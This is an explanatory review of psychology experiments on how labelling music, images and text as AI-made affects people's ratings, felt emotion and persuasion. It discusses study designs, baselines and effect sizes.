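# Disclosure of AI authorship and emotionally persuasive synthetic content

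## Terms, and how a label experiment works

Disclosure of AI authorship means telling an audience that artificial intelligence made or altered what they are hearing, reading or looking at. It became a practical matter once generative AI, software that turns a short written request into a finished song, picture or text, could produce work that people struggle to tell from human work. Some governments now require disclosure. Psychologists study it mainly through experiments in which they show people some content, vary what they say about its maker, and measure the response. Much of this content is meant to stir emotion, such as music, fiction, words of comfort and emotional appeals. People often rate such content lower when they learn that AI made it. Whether it also moves or persuades them less is a separate question that is harder to test.

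Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, played 250 people the same piece of music, which an AI system had composed and performed. They told half of the listeners about the AI and the other half only that an artist had composed and performed the piece, leaving them to assume the artist was human. Listeners who assumed a human artist rated the quality of the piece at 7.33 out of 10 on average, against 6.33 among those who knew about the AI. Their ratings of how much emotion the music had stirred averaged 5.58, against 5.18 in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores on a longer questionnaire, covering feelings such as awe and fascination, differed slightly (3.09 against 2.90 on a five-point scale), though only on a lenient test that looks for differences in the predicted direction alone.

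Everyone heard music made by AI, so the music had a single *origin*, meaning who or what actually made it. It had two *attributions*. An attribution is who or what people believe made a work, whether they were told or guessed.

This report also distinguishes four kinds of response. A rating of quality or liking is a judgement of the work. An *affective response* is what the audience feels, which researchers measure by self-report, by bodily signals such as heart rate or pupil size, or by behaviour. *Perceived emotion* is the emotion a person recognises in a work. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of 18 listener studies, point out that someone can hear that a piece is sad without feeling sad, and can feel stirred by music without liking it. A *persuasion effect* is the change in a person's belief, attitude or action that a message causes. Agudo's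 piano piece could not have had a measurable persuasion effect, because it contained no argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by contrast, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before they read a message about it, and the persuasion effect is how far the message shifts that rating.

### Three designs

The simplest way to compare AI-made and human-made work is a blind comparison, in which people judge different works without labels. This can show whether AI output matches human output at, say, calming people down, but not why, because two pieces of music differ in more than their origin. He and Sun list composition, mixing, loudness and familiarity among the possible explanations.

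Listeners who see no label still form beliefs about who made the music. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, asked listeners to choose between two unlabeled calming tracks, one from the music generator Suno and one by a human producer. Of the 34 who preferred the AI track, 32 thought a human had made it. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, even conservatory-trained listeners could not reliably identify the AI music, and their ratings were still associated with their guesses about the maker. The ratings may have shaped the guesses, since someone who enjoys a piece may decide for that reason that a person wrote it.

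To isolate the effect of attribution, researchers keep the work the same and change only the label, as Agudo and colleagues did. If they assign people to labels at random and find a difference larger than chance would produce, they can attribute it to the label. Because the work's origin never varies, an experiment that uses only AI-made music cannot show how the same listeners would have responded to human music, or whether an AI label does more damage to a piece that already sounds mechanical. Researchers also usually have to mislead one of the groups.

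The 2 × 2 design varies both the source of a work (AI or human) and its label. Researchers show each kind of work under an AI label to some people and under a human label to others. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) argue for this design in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* because earlier studies of synthetic faces varied either the image, without controlling what viewers believed about its source, or the label, while keeping the image's source the same. Varying both lets researchers tell whether a response comes from the work, the label, or a mismatch between the two.

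Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, tested the effect of labels on piano music. Four clips were by human composers, including Mozart and Ravel, and four were by AIVA, a composing program that had used the human clips as models. Each of 300 people heard eight clips, four labelled as human and four as AI. They imagined a story while listening to 57 per cent of the clips with the human label and 50 per cent of those with the AI label. Whether the actual composer was human or AI made no detectable difference. The label result deserves more confidence because it draws on some 2,400 ratings from people who heard music under both labels. The comparison of actual composers rests on only four pieces of each kind, so it could easily miss a real difference between human and AI composition.

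A simpler version of the 2 × 2 design pairs a human work with an AI work and swaps the labels for some of the audience. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also did this. In their study, 41 per cent of listeners preferred the calming AI track under correct labels and 72 per cent under swapped ones, but judgements of which track better produced the intended emotion did not shift reliably. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style similarly chose the AI passage 61.5 per cent of the time when it carried the human label. Pairing the works may exaggerate the effect of labels, however. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, label effects weakened substantially when participants did not have to compare human and AI efforts directly.

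### Penalty compared with what?

In an invented example, listeners rate a song 3.2 out of 5 when the label names a human composer, and 2.9 when the label names AI or there is no label. The song scores 0.3 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, which a headline would report as a penalty for AI. But the AI label doesn't lower the score compared with no label, so the whole difference in this example comes from the human label raising it.

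A *label penalty* is the drop in ratings when the same work carries an AI label. It means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group was told. That group is told that a person made the work in a *human-label baseline* and is told nothing about authorship in a *no-label baseline*.

The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played 178 people excerpts from one pool of AI-generated music. Average liking was 3.15 among those who thought they were hearing film soundtracks, 2.87 among those who knew that AI had composed the music, and 2.89 in a third group. The intensity of felt emotion did not differ across the groups. The third group is an imperfect no-label baseline because the researchers told its listeners to expect a mixture of human and AI music and to guess the maker each time, so they listened with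 suspicion.

The pattern reverses in *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which showed 618 South Korean adults short videos of handwriting or finger dancing, all human-made. An AI label lowered viewers' estimates of the creator's effort below the unlabelled level, while a "creator made" label did not raise them, as one would expect if people assume a human maker unless told otherwise. This result concerns perceived effort, not how much viewers liked the videos. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found yet another order when 254 people read very short AI-written stories. The stories scored 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line, but these differences were too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of that size.

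The no-label baseline is usually the right one for judging a rule that requires AI labels, because the rule adds a notice to work that would otherwise have none. The exception is work presented as made by invented people. Wu and Holmes mention The Velvet Sundown, a "band" with over a million monthly Spotify listeners in 2025, whose songs, album art and social media presence all came from AI. For listeners who believe the musicians are real, an AI label replaces a false human attribution, so the human-label baseline is the closer match.

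The no-label baseline may also shift. *Spillover* is the effect of labelling some items on how people judge unlabelled ones. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research on credibility warnings in which items without a warning gained credibility because others carried one. If audiences came to expect a label on everything AI makes, they would have reason to assume that an unlabelled song was made by a human, and the no-label condition would become more like a human-label condition.

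### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The *effect size d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average, and "pooled" means combined across the two groups. In Agudo's experiment, the groups' average quality ratings differed by one point and the pooled standard deviation was about 1.8 points, which gives *d* = 0.55. For the single question about felt emotion, *d* was 0.18.

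A *d* can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group scores above a randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring group. That probability is about 56 per cent at *d* = 0.2 and about 65 per cent at *d* = 0.55, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives the conversion as Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both groups, so it suits ratings that pile up at one end of a scale badly.

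Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns against calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even at *d* = 0.1. Lakens also shows that *d* can be calculated in different ways. When the same people rate both versions, researchers sometimes divide by the spread of the changes in people's ratings instead of the spread of the ratings themselves. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the same ratings that give a *d* of 0.2 by the second method give about 0.32 by the first.

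A "non-significant" result needs similar care. With 250 people, Agudo and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, so they could have missed a real effect of 0.18.

### What counts as a label, and as AI-made

An *AI label* is a notice that people can see or hear, stating that AI made or altered the content. A *machine-readable mark* is a watermark or piece of metadata that software can detect but audiences normally do not notice. A mark changes who or what people think made the content only when a platform detects it and adds a notice, so the experiments on labels apply to marks only then.

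Readers can miss visible labels too. Todasco and Cesare put the author line directly above a story of about 200 words, and 43 of their 300 recruits could not afterwards identify the authorship information they had received. All but one of them answered a question about the story correctly, so they had been reading. As is common, the researchers dropped these people from the analysis, so their estimates describe only readers who took in the label. Any effect on a distracted public would probably be weaker.

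A label's wording also matters. The AI label in the policy experiment attributed the message to an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which signaled expertise as well as machine authorship.

How much AI contributes to a work also varies. He and Sun separate full generation, where a system produces a nearly complete work from a prompt, from assistance, where a person keeps control and uses AI for parts of the job, and from co-creation, where the two trade material back and forth. In the 16 experiments of *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ratings of creative writing fell even when people believed that the writer had only had help from AI. Researchers' own materials can also mix human and AI work. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) credited the same songs to a human musician or to an AI model and found no significant difference in liking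 or felt emotion among 400 listeners. Neither credit was entirely accurate, because humans had written and sung the songs but software had replaced the singers' voices with cloned ones.

### What "protection" could mean

People who favour AI labels often say that labels protect audiences. This can mean preventing false beliefs about authorship. Researchers can test for this by asking people afterwards who made the work and checking whether the label made their answers more accurate.

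A more ambitious aim is to reduce unwanted influence, which experiments test by checking whether the affective response or the persuasion effect is smaller with a label than without one. Stories can persuade through *narrative transportation*, an absorption in the plot that tends to lower resistance to the story's message. A label might help if it prompted *counterarguing*, the silent raising of objections while reading or listening. Unwanted influence is most worrying with *emotionally optimised generation*, which means producing or adapting content to cause a chosen feeling or an emotional reaction such as engagement. But much emotional influence is welcome. People put on sad songs to feel something, and a label that dulled the feeling would take away part of what they wanted.

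Labels can also help people choose whether to seek out AI work, avoid it or carry on regardless. They can do this without changing the average response. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the label barely changed average ratings, but readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label than when it carried a human name. Readers who liked AI showed no such gap.

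A disclosure can achieve one of these aims without another, even within a single experiment. At the end of their study, Agudo and colleagues told the listeners who had believed the artist was human that it was an AI. These listeners then lowered their rating of the artist's sensitivity (*d* = 0.65), but their rating of the emotion they had felt did not change. The disclosure appears to have corrected their belief about the artist without changing the music's effect on them, although they had rated that emotion only minutes earlier and may have just repeated their answer.

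## Blind comparisons of AI-made and human-made work

AI-made work can move people who do not know its origin. It is less clear whether AI-made work moves them as much as human-made work does, and most of the evidence concerns music.

*Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) measured bodily responses as well as ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 88 people to three groups and showed everyone the same 14 short video clips, ranging from a wildlife documentary to an ice cream advertisement. One group heard human-made film music. The other two heard music from the version of Stable Audio available in spring 2024, a program that generates sound from a written prompt. The researchers waited until the end to ask viewers whether they thought a human or an AI had made the soundtracks.

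Viewers' pupils were wider with AI music, averaging 4.37 and 4.31 millimetres in the two AI groups against 4.20 in the human-music group. The AI groups also reported more arousal, meaning how stirred up they felt, with averages of 5.40 and 5.56 on a nine-point scale against 4.93. How pleasant or unpleasant viewers felt hardly differed. Blinking differed reliably only between the two AI groups. Skin resistance, which falls as arousal rises, was highest in one of the AI groups. This would suggest that those viewers were the calmest, but they reported more arousal than the viewers who heard human music.

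Wider pupils can also be a sign of mental effort. Viewers found the AI music less familiar, and Fišer and colleagues suggest that it took more work to process. The reported significance levels also overstate how certain the differences are. The skin resistance statistics are larger than 88 independent readings could produce, so the analysis must have counted each person's 14 viewings as if they came from 14 people. Pupil size and skin resistance also vary a lot between individuals. With about 29 people in a group, a few viewers with naturally large pupils could account for much of the difference in pupil size.

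Even a solid difference would not have shown that the music's origin caused it, because the groups heard different music. The researchers chose the human tracks from a database of 110 excerpts written for other films, picking those with emotion ratings closest to each clip's. For one AI group, the prompts described what the clip showed, and viewers rated that group's music as the best fit. The other AI group is a fairer comparison, because its prompts contained only emotion ratings. It too had wider pupils and higher reported arousal than the human-music group. But its music still differed from the human tracks in more than origin, as in any blind comparison.

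AI soundtracks from 2024 do not seem to have weakened the clips' emotional effect in any obvious way. It is hard to conclude more because the main experiment had no silent condition, and the images may have produced most of the emotion.

### Where human music came out ahead

Other blind comparisons favour human music. A 2026 experiment by Chen and Collins on Japanese pop, as summarised by He and Sun, included 101 people in its final analysis. Listeners had difficulty telling the AI excerpts from the human ones, yet judged the human excerpts more emotionally intense.

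In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, Qi, Song and Yu (2026) tested which emotions listeners perceived in music rather than which they felt. They analysed answers from 283 education students at a college in Sichuan, China, none with formal music training. The students heard 30-second orchestral pieces from Suno V3, a 2024 music generator, and excerpts by composers including Chopin, Beethoven and Bernard Herrmann. They chose from eight emotions, so random guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time.

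| Intended emotion | Recognised in human music | Recognised in Suno music |
|---|---|---|
| Rage | 78.4% | 53.0% |
| Ecstasy | 63.6% | 42.1% |
| Terror | 63.6% | 46.6% |
| Grief | 92.2% | 88.0% |

The gap for grief could be due to chance. The other three are too large for that, and Qi and colleagues conclude that AI has more trouble with intense, high-energy emotions. That conclusion goes further than the data support, because only the gap for rage was reliably larger than the gap for grief, and each emotion had just four pieces from each source. In a pre-test, at least 80 per cent of 30 similar listeners had picked the intended emotion for every Suno piece. The figure for ecstasy was only 42 per cent in the main experiment, which played the pieces in sets of four over a loudspeaker in a classroom, so the setting may have mattered a good deal as well as the music.

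By contrast, in another small study in He and Sun's review, 22 participants recognised "energetic" AI clips more accurately than "peaceful" or "sluggish" ones. The study included no human-made music, so it shows which emotions the generators conveyed best but not where they fell furthest behind composers.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri come closer to a matched comparison. They gave Suno and a human producer the same written briefs, one for a calming track and one for an upbeat track, and tested the results on 152 people in September 2024. Of the 51 listeners who saw no labels, about half chose the AI track as the more effective of the calming pair, but only 12 per cent did so for the upbeat pair. Their ratings of their own emotions were consistent with these choices. They felt more "energetic, lively" with the human upbeat track, while "relaxed, peaceful" feelings did not differ reliably between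 the calming tracks.

Of the 20 listeners who heard the tracks without labels and preferred the upbeat AI one, 13 rated the human one as more effective. A platform that measured only preference would miss this difference. The study used only one pair of tracks for each mood, so a different human producer or another Suno track might have reversed the result. Ray Chaudhuri also worked for Myndstream, the wellness music company that supplied the human tracks, although Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently.

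### Can people tell?

People mostly cannot tell AI-made work from human-made work, or do so only a little better than by guessing. The largest test here is an online quiz from late 2024, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed in *Beauty Is Human*. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The quiz used 24 human works, from Renaissance paintings to digital illustrations, and 26 AI images. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60 per cent. They judged 63 per cent of the human pictures and 42 per cent of the AI pictures to be human-made.

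The organiser deliberately made the quiz hard by screening out AI images with obvious faults such as garbled text or malformed hands. Respondents were probably more interested in AI than the general public, which should have helped them. Expertise in art also helped, but experts were still unreliable on average. People who described art as their job or greatest passion, and considered themselves experts, averaged 67 per cent, against 59 per cent for those with almost no knowledge of art.

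People sometimes do worse than chance. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's study, 51 listeners heard the tracks without labels. Of these, 39 thought the calming AI track was human-made, and 41 thought the calming human track was AI-made. Errors this consistent suggest that listeners shared an idea of what AI music sounds like, which this pair of tracks happened to contradict. They did better on the upbeat pair, which 57 per cent identified correctly. Musical experience made no detectable difference.

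Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Can you tell AI music from human music*, Sun (2026) describes playing short melodies to the audience at a talk in a San Diego bar. The audience was wrong about as often as it was right, and some people who felt sure they had spotted the AI clips had picked melodies by human composers. That was an informal demonstration, but Chen and colleagues cite research on AI-generated faces in which the people who made the most errors were also the most confident.

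The best-known result for writing is now mostly of historical interest because the model it tested is obsolete. In a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery, ordinary readers were shown five poems by poets including Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, had written in the style of other poets. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 230 participants who received no information about authorship. These participants could not tell the AI poems from the human ones, identifying the source correctly 47 per cent of the time. They judged the AI poems human more often than the human poems (61 against 55 per cent) and rated them as better (5.30 out of 7 against 4.18).

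The other studies also tested old generators. Qi and colleagues published in July 2026 but tested a 2024 version of Suno. By the time Fišer and colleagues published, Stable Audio had been updated, and they considered the new version significantly better than the one they had used. The human advantage in conveying rage or energy may have shrunk since 2024, so those results are a poor guide to current systems. The finding that people struggle to identify AI work is more likely to still apply, since there is little reason to expect newer generators' work to be easier to spot.

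### Favourites and believed authorship

When people guess who made a work, they tend to credit a human with the things they like. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's study, almost all the listeners who preferred the calming AI track and were not told who made it thought a human had. This is a little less striking because most listeners overall made that mistake, including roughly four in ten of those who did not prefer the AI track. For the upbeat pair, 12 of the 19 people who preferred the AI track and guessed its origin thought a human had made it.

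The picture quiz shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. After judging the pictures, 9,152 people named a favourite that they had also judged. They had called their favourite human 77 per cent of the time, while other respondents called the same pictures human 55 per cent of the time. To rule out the possibility that some people just answer "human" more often, or that some pictures look human to everyone, Chen and colleagues fitted this model:

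JudgedHuman*ᵢⱼ* = β · Favourite*ᵢⱼ* + α*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

JudgedHuman is 1 if person *i* judged picture *j* to be human-made and 0 otherwise, and Favourite is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite. α is the person's general tendency to answer "human", γ is how human the picture looks to people in general, and ε is whatever remains. The estimate of β was 22.1, meaning that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for their general tendency to answer "human" and the picture's appearance.

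The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites. It was just as strong among people who had never seen any of the pictures, so recognising famous paintings did not fully explain it. Looking for technical errors, the most common strategy, did not weaken it. Liking a picture was a poor guide to whether a human had made it, because AI images made up a slightly larger share of favourites than of the other pictures.

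People may enjoy a work more because they believe that a human made it. Experiments with labels show that information about authorship can change ratings, and the link between enjoying a work and believing it human-made was strongest among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art (25 points, against 17 among those with the highest). Respondents also chose their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen from those they had already decided were human-made.

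The influence could equally run from enjoyment to belief, with people judging that a human made a work because it moves them. In rare cases, respondents explained a "human" verdict by the picture's beauty or artistic vision. If people do treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, training AI systems on audience approval would also make their work harder to recognise as AI-made.

In the poetry experiment, readers rated each poem before they guessed its author, and each extra point for quality went with an 11.5-point higher chance of a "human" verdict. Readers may still have formed an opinion about the author first, because the consent page had mentioned perceptions of authorship. A reader who suspected a machine early in the poem could have rated it lower as a result. An earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues describe randomised the order of the two questions for 65 people looking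 at 60 images, and the order made no difference.

Liking a work and thinking a human made it may be linked without either causing the other. A viewer who senses intention in a picture may be more likely both to like it and to think it human-made, and people may also try to keep their answers consistent. The direction of cause was also unclear in Wu and Holmes's first study, in which people heard unlabelled human music and imagined fewer and less engaging stories for the pieces they took to be computer-generated. The belief may have discouraged the stories, or a piece that prompted no story may have seemed mechanical. Wu and Holmes then tested the effect of belief by assigning the labels themselves. To test whether enjoyment affects belief, Chen and colleagues propose changing how much people enjoy a work for some unrelated reason, then pointing out that reason to some of them. If people treat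 their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, pointing out the reason should weaken the link between enjoyment and belief.

People who dislike AI art can still prefer an AI image and mistake it for human work. Among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI image as their favourite, and four-fifths of those believed that a human had made it, even though this group was the most accurate overall at telling AI images from human ones. An AI label would have corrected a belief that the mistaken respondents presumably cared about, but it might not have changed what they liked. When Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri told 50 listeners that their labels had been swapped, 17 said that this changed their judgement of the tracks and 29 said that it did not.

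## Experiments that change only the label on music

In fewer than half of the 18 studies in He and Sun's review, researchers played everyone the same music and varied only what they said about its maker. In several of those experiments, people liked the music less, or thought it was worse, when they believed AI had made it. The evidence that they also felt less emotion is weaker and depends on which feelings the researchers asked about. Almost all of these experiments compared music labeled as AI-made with music labeled as human-made, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a platform adds an AI label to previously unlabeled music.

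### Classical, electronic and pop

Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2022), in *Ai Composer Bias*, ran five experiments, each with 136 to 399 people. Human composers had written all of the music. At first the researchers asked people to rate electronic and classical excerpts and guess who had composed them. People guessed AI more often for the electronic music, and they liked an excerpt less if they thought AI had composed it. That link is as ambiguous as the one in the picture quiz, so the researchers then told people whether AI or a human had composed the music. The AI label did not consistently make people like electronic music less, but it did reduce their liking for classical excerpts, which sound more human.

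According to Stammer and colleagues, Shank's team attributed this to the "AI-sounding" qualities of electronic music. The idea is plausible, but He and Sun treat it as provisional because nobody directly measured the expectations it relies on. Stammer's own experiment covered 15 subgenres, from trance to bossa nova and doom metal, and the effect of the label showed no sign of varying between them. This makes genre a less convincing explanation for the mixed results elsewhere, but it doesn't refute Shank's result, because the experiment used only about five songs per subgenre and no classical music.

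Experimental design may matter as much as genre. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that Shank's effects were stronger when the same people heard music under both labels than when separate groups heard one label each. People who hear both labels can compare them, and may also guess what the researchers are looking for. But listeners whose playlists mix labelled and unlabelled songs can make the same comparison, so the stronger effects are not necessarily less realistic.

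One experiment with pop music found no penalty for the AI label. Chia, Hartanto and Tong (2025), whose study He and Sun summarise, played eight AI-generated pop songs to 64 people and labelled the songs at random as human or AI. Songs scored higher on positive emotion when labelled as AI. Most of the other ratings, which included liking, quality and willingness to buy, did not differ. The result for positive emotion is weak evidence that an AI label makes pop music more uplifting, because the researchers measured at least six outcomes, and the more outcomes a study has, the more likely it is that one will pass the usual statistical test by luck. Still, everyone heard both labels, so a large penalty should have been visible even with only 64 people.

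In an earlier experiment with 86 people, Tigre Moura and Maw (2021) also found that information about the composer did not consistently change how people rated songs. Yet their survey of 446 people found fairly negative attitudes to AI-composed music, especially among music professionals. People may object to AI music in general and still respond to a particular song much as they would if they didn't know AI had composed it.

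### Liking less without feeling less

The clearest evidence of a change in feeling comes from a 2025 experiment by Ansani and colleagues, in which 120 people watched videos of three classical piano performances. Each performance had two versions with identical sound. In one, a professional pianist pretended to play. In the other, the piano played by itself, supposedly controlled by an AI. People rated the pianist's version as more likeable, more engaging and better in quality, and its emotion as more pleasant (higher *valence*). Arousal ratings hardly differed. The effect varied with people's attitudes to AI, but not clearly with their musical expertise.

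Stammer and colleagues report that some participants described musical differences between the versions that did not exist. This suggests that beliefs about the performer can affect what people think they hear. However, the videos differed in more than attribution. One showed a person at the keyboard, and a pianist's posture and gestures can convey emotion on their own. A video of a self-playing piano reproducing a named pianist's performance would have helped separate the effect of the belief from the effect of seeing a performer. The effect could be smaller for songs on streaming services, where listeners often don't see a performer.

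Other experiments also found lower liking without a clear drop in arousal. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that in Friedman and Taylor (2014), people liked "happy" music less and thought it worse when they believed a computer had composed it, but their ratings of valence, arousal, enjoyment and interest did not differ significantly. In Shank's experiments, the label affected liking and quality more consistently than valence or arousal. Agudo's listeners rated the quality of the piano piece a full point lower but did not report reliably less emotion.

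He and Sun conclude from the whole body of work that information about the maker affects considered judgements more consistently than immediate feelings, and they propose that the two arise through partly separate processes. The pattern is real but easy to overstate. A significant drop in liking and a non-significant drop in arousal do not prove that the label affected liking more. Showing that would require comparing the two drops directly. Arousal is also a narrow measure, because a listener can be just as alert as before but less touched. He and Sun also did not combine the results statistically, because the studies measured such different things.

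The experiment by Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also provides weak evidence that labels affect what listeners feel. Both the listeners given correct labels and those given none felt more "energetic, lively" with the human upbeat track than with the AI one. The difference was not significant among listeners who heard the same tracks with the labels swapped. The false AI label may have dampened the response to the human track, or the false human label may have lifted the response to the AI track. But each group had only about 50 people, so a difference in the swapped-label group could have gone undetected.

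### Is the body's response a sign of threat?

Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou (2025) ran two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, that took laboratory methods into an everyday setting. Everyone heard the same music, described as made by either AI or a human. According to He and Sun, people who believed AI had made the music appreciated it less, reported less intense emotion and showed lower parasympathetic activity. The effects were stronger among people who regarded creativity as uniquely human.

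The parasympathetic system is the branch of the nervous system that slows the heart and helps the body rest and digest. Researchers usually estimate its activity from the timing of heartbeats. The heart speeds up a little as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, and this variation tends to be larger when parasympathetic influence is strong. Danger or stress weakens this influence, and the heart can then speed up quickly. Dunham and colleagues therefore interpreted the lower activity to mean that listeners found the idea of AI music threatening.

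Listeners rated their emotions as weaker when music was labelled as AI-made, and their heart data indicated that their bodies were less relaxed. Weaker emotion alone would not obviously make people less relaxed, so the heart data suggest that the label had some other effect as well. One possible explanation is that listeners felt threatened.

Concentration could also explain the drop in parasympathetic activity, which falls when people do demanding mental work. Someone who has just learned that AI made a piece may start listening for mistakes. A change in breathing can alter the measurement as well. The stronger effect among people who think creativity is uniquely human fits both threat and concentration, because they have the most reason to feel threatened and to listen sceptically. Researchers could test this by asking some people to listen for wrong notes in music they believe a human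 made. If their parasympathetic activity fell by as much, concentration would be enough to explain the effect.

Another experiment provides mild evidence against threat as a general reaction. Fleckenstein and colleagues asked 400 people how much sadness and tension they felt while listening to songs. When the description of the maker was morally neutral, those who believed AI had made the songs scored 0.6 points lower on a 100-point scale of unease than those who believed a human musician had. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from 4.4 points lower to 3.1 higher. A strong sense of threat should have produced more tension than that, although people may not notice or report a mild one. Separately, He and Sun warn against applying the threat interpretation to other music and other listeners.

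Bodily measures are ambiguous even without labels. Viewers in Fišer's experiment had wider pupils with AI soundtracks, although nobody had told them about AI. Brain imaging is somewhat more specific. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Steinbeis and Koelsch in which believing that a human rather than a computer had composed the music changed activity in brain areas involved in understanding other people's minds. Listeners who think a person composed the music may be trying to work out what that person meant.

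### Imagined stories

Wu and Holmes tested a consequence of this idea. People often imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music, and they may be less likely to if they think nobody was trying to express anything. In their first study, 99 people heard six pieces, all by human composers, and guessed whether a human or a computer had composed each one. The researchers combined each guess with the listener's confidence to give a score from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly a human). Most participants imagined stories for some pieces but not others. For these participants, the pieces that prompted a story scored 25 on average and the rest scored −17.

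In Wu and Holmes's second study, in which they assigned the labels, the drop from 57 to 50 per cent amounts to about one fewer story for every 14 clips. The label also made the imagined stories less vivid and engaging, lowering their average rating on a six-point scale from 3.42 to 3.23, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Ratings of how moving, intense and enjoyable the music was followed a similar pattern, as did ratings of how much it seemed to be trying to express something. Wu and Holmes suggest that all of these impressions may help explain the effect, and they leave it to future research to determine which inference about AI matters most.

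These differences are small, but they appeared for nearly every piece, whether Mozart or a program composed it. The effect on engagement looked somewhat larger for the AI-composed pieces, though this could be due to chance. Wu and Holmes also report two earlier experiments that used longer descriptions of the composer instead of a bare label. The differences were similar in size, but most were not statistically significant. Those experiments were too small to be strong evidence either way, so the finding rests mainly on the one larger study.

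Because that study compared the AI label with a human label, it cannot show whether the AI label suppressed stories or the human label encouraged them. Its results also may not apply to expressive recordings, because the researchers generated all the audio from digital scores, without a performer's phrasing, so that people would believe either label. Listeners to an expressive recording might find it easier to imagine a story whatever the label, or they might be more disappointed to learn that no human had played it.

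### A null result that leaves room for an effect

*Moral echoes*, by Fleckenstein and colleagues, is one of the few experiments to use singing. Its 400 British and American listeners each read three short descriptions of a musician or an AI model and heard a song after each one. One description was neutral, one included good deeds and one included harmful behaviour, such as a folk-pop artist's abuse of aspiring performers. The researchers told listeners the study was about memory, and had the lyrics sung in Norwegian so that listeners would not understand them.

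Compared with neutral descriptions, descriptions of harmful behaviour by the supposed maker lowered people's ratings of how moved they felt by 5.4 points out of 100 and their liking by 7.2 points. Believing that AI had made the song had no significant effect on any of the eight outcomes. This could suggest that listeners care about how a musician behaves but not about whether the musician is human.

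The numbers do not support so strong a contrast. With neutral descriptions, listeners in the AI groups gave lower ratings on every positive measure:

| Response (0–100) | Difference with AI attribution | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling moved | −4.3 | −10.4 to 1.8 |
| Beauty | −5.7 | −11.5 to 0.05 |
| Liking | −4.1 | −10.1 to 1.9 |
| Feeling connected | −2.3 | −8.6 to 3.9 |

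All four intervals include zero, but they also include drops as large as those caused by harmful behaviour. The experiment was much better at detecting the effect of behaviour, because every listener read all three kinds of description but was told about only one kind of maker. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between AI and human makers may have had too few participants.

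The descriptions of AI may also have weakened the contrast. One mentioned a team of university researchers who had built the model to comfort grieving people. Listeners could have been judging that team, so both groups may have been responding to human makers. The experiment also does not cover songs in which the lyrics carry much of the emotion, because nobody could follow the words. Listeners might well mind AI authorship more when a song is about a bereavement that nobody suffered.

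### Three labels and what they imply for a rule

The experiment by Stammer and colleagues is the most useful for judging a labelling rule because it had more than two groups. The researchers generated 76 instrumental pieces with Suno and Stable Audio. Each of the 178 participants heard 18 pieces and rated how much they liked each one and how strongly they felt nine kinds of emotion, such as wonder, tenderness and tension. The researchers told them to rate what they felt, not what the music seemed to express.

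| What listeners were told | Liking (1–5) | Emotional intensity, averaged by person (0–100) | Emotional intensity, averaged by song (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are film soundtracks | 3.15 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| AI composed this music | 2.87 | 29.2 | 23.4 |
| Some is human and some is AI; guess which | 2.89 | 29.4 | 21.9 |

The two columns for emotion lead to different conclusions. When the researchers averaged each person's ratings and compared people, the groups did not differ significantly. When they averaged each song's ratings and compared songs, the soundtrack group reported clearly stronger emotion. The comparison of people is the better test because the researchers assigned labels to people. Each group had only about 60 listeners, and a few who habitually give high ratings can raise the averages of many songs at once. The analysis by song does not account for this, so it overstates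 how certain the difference is.

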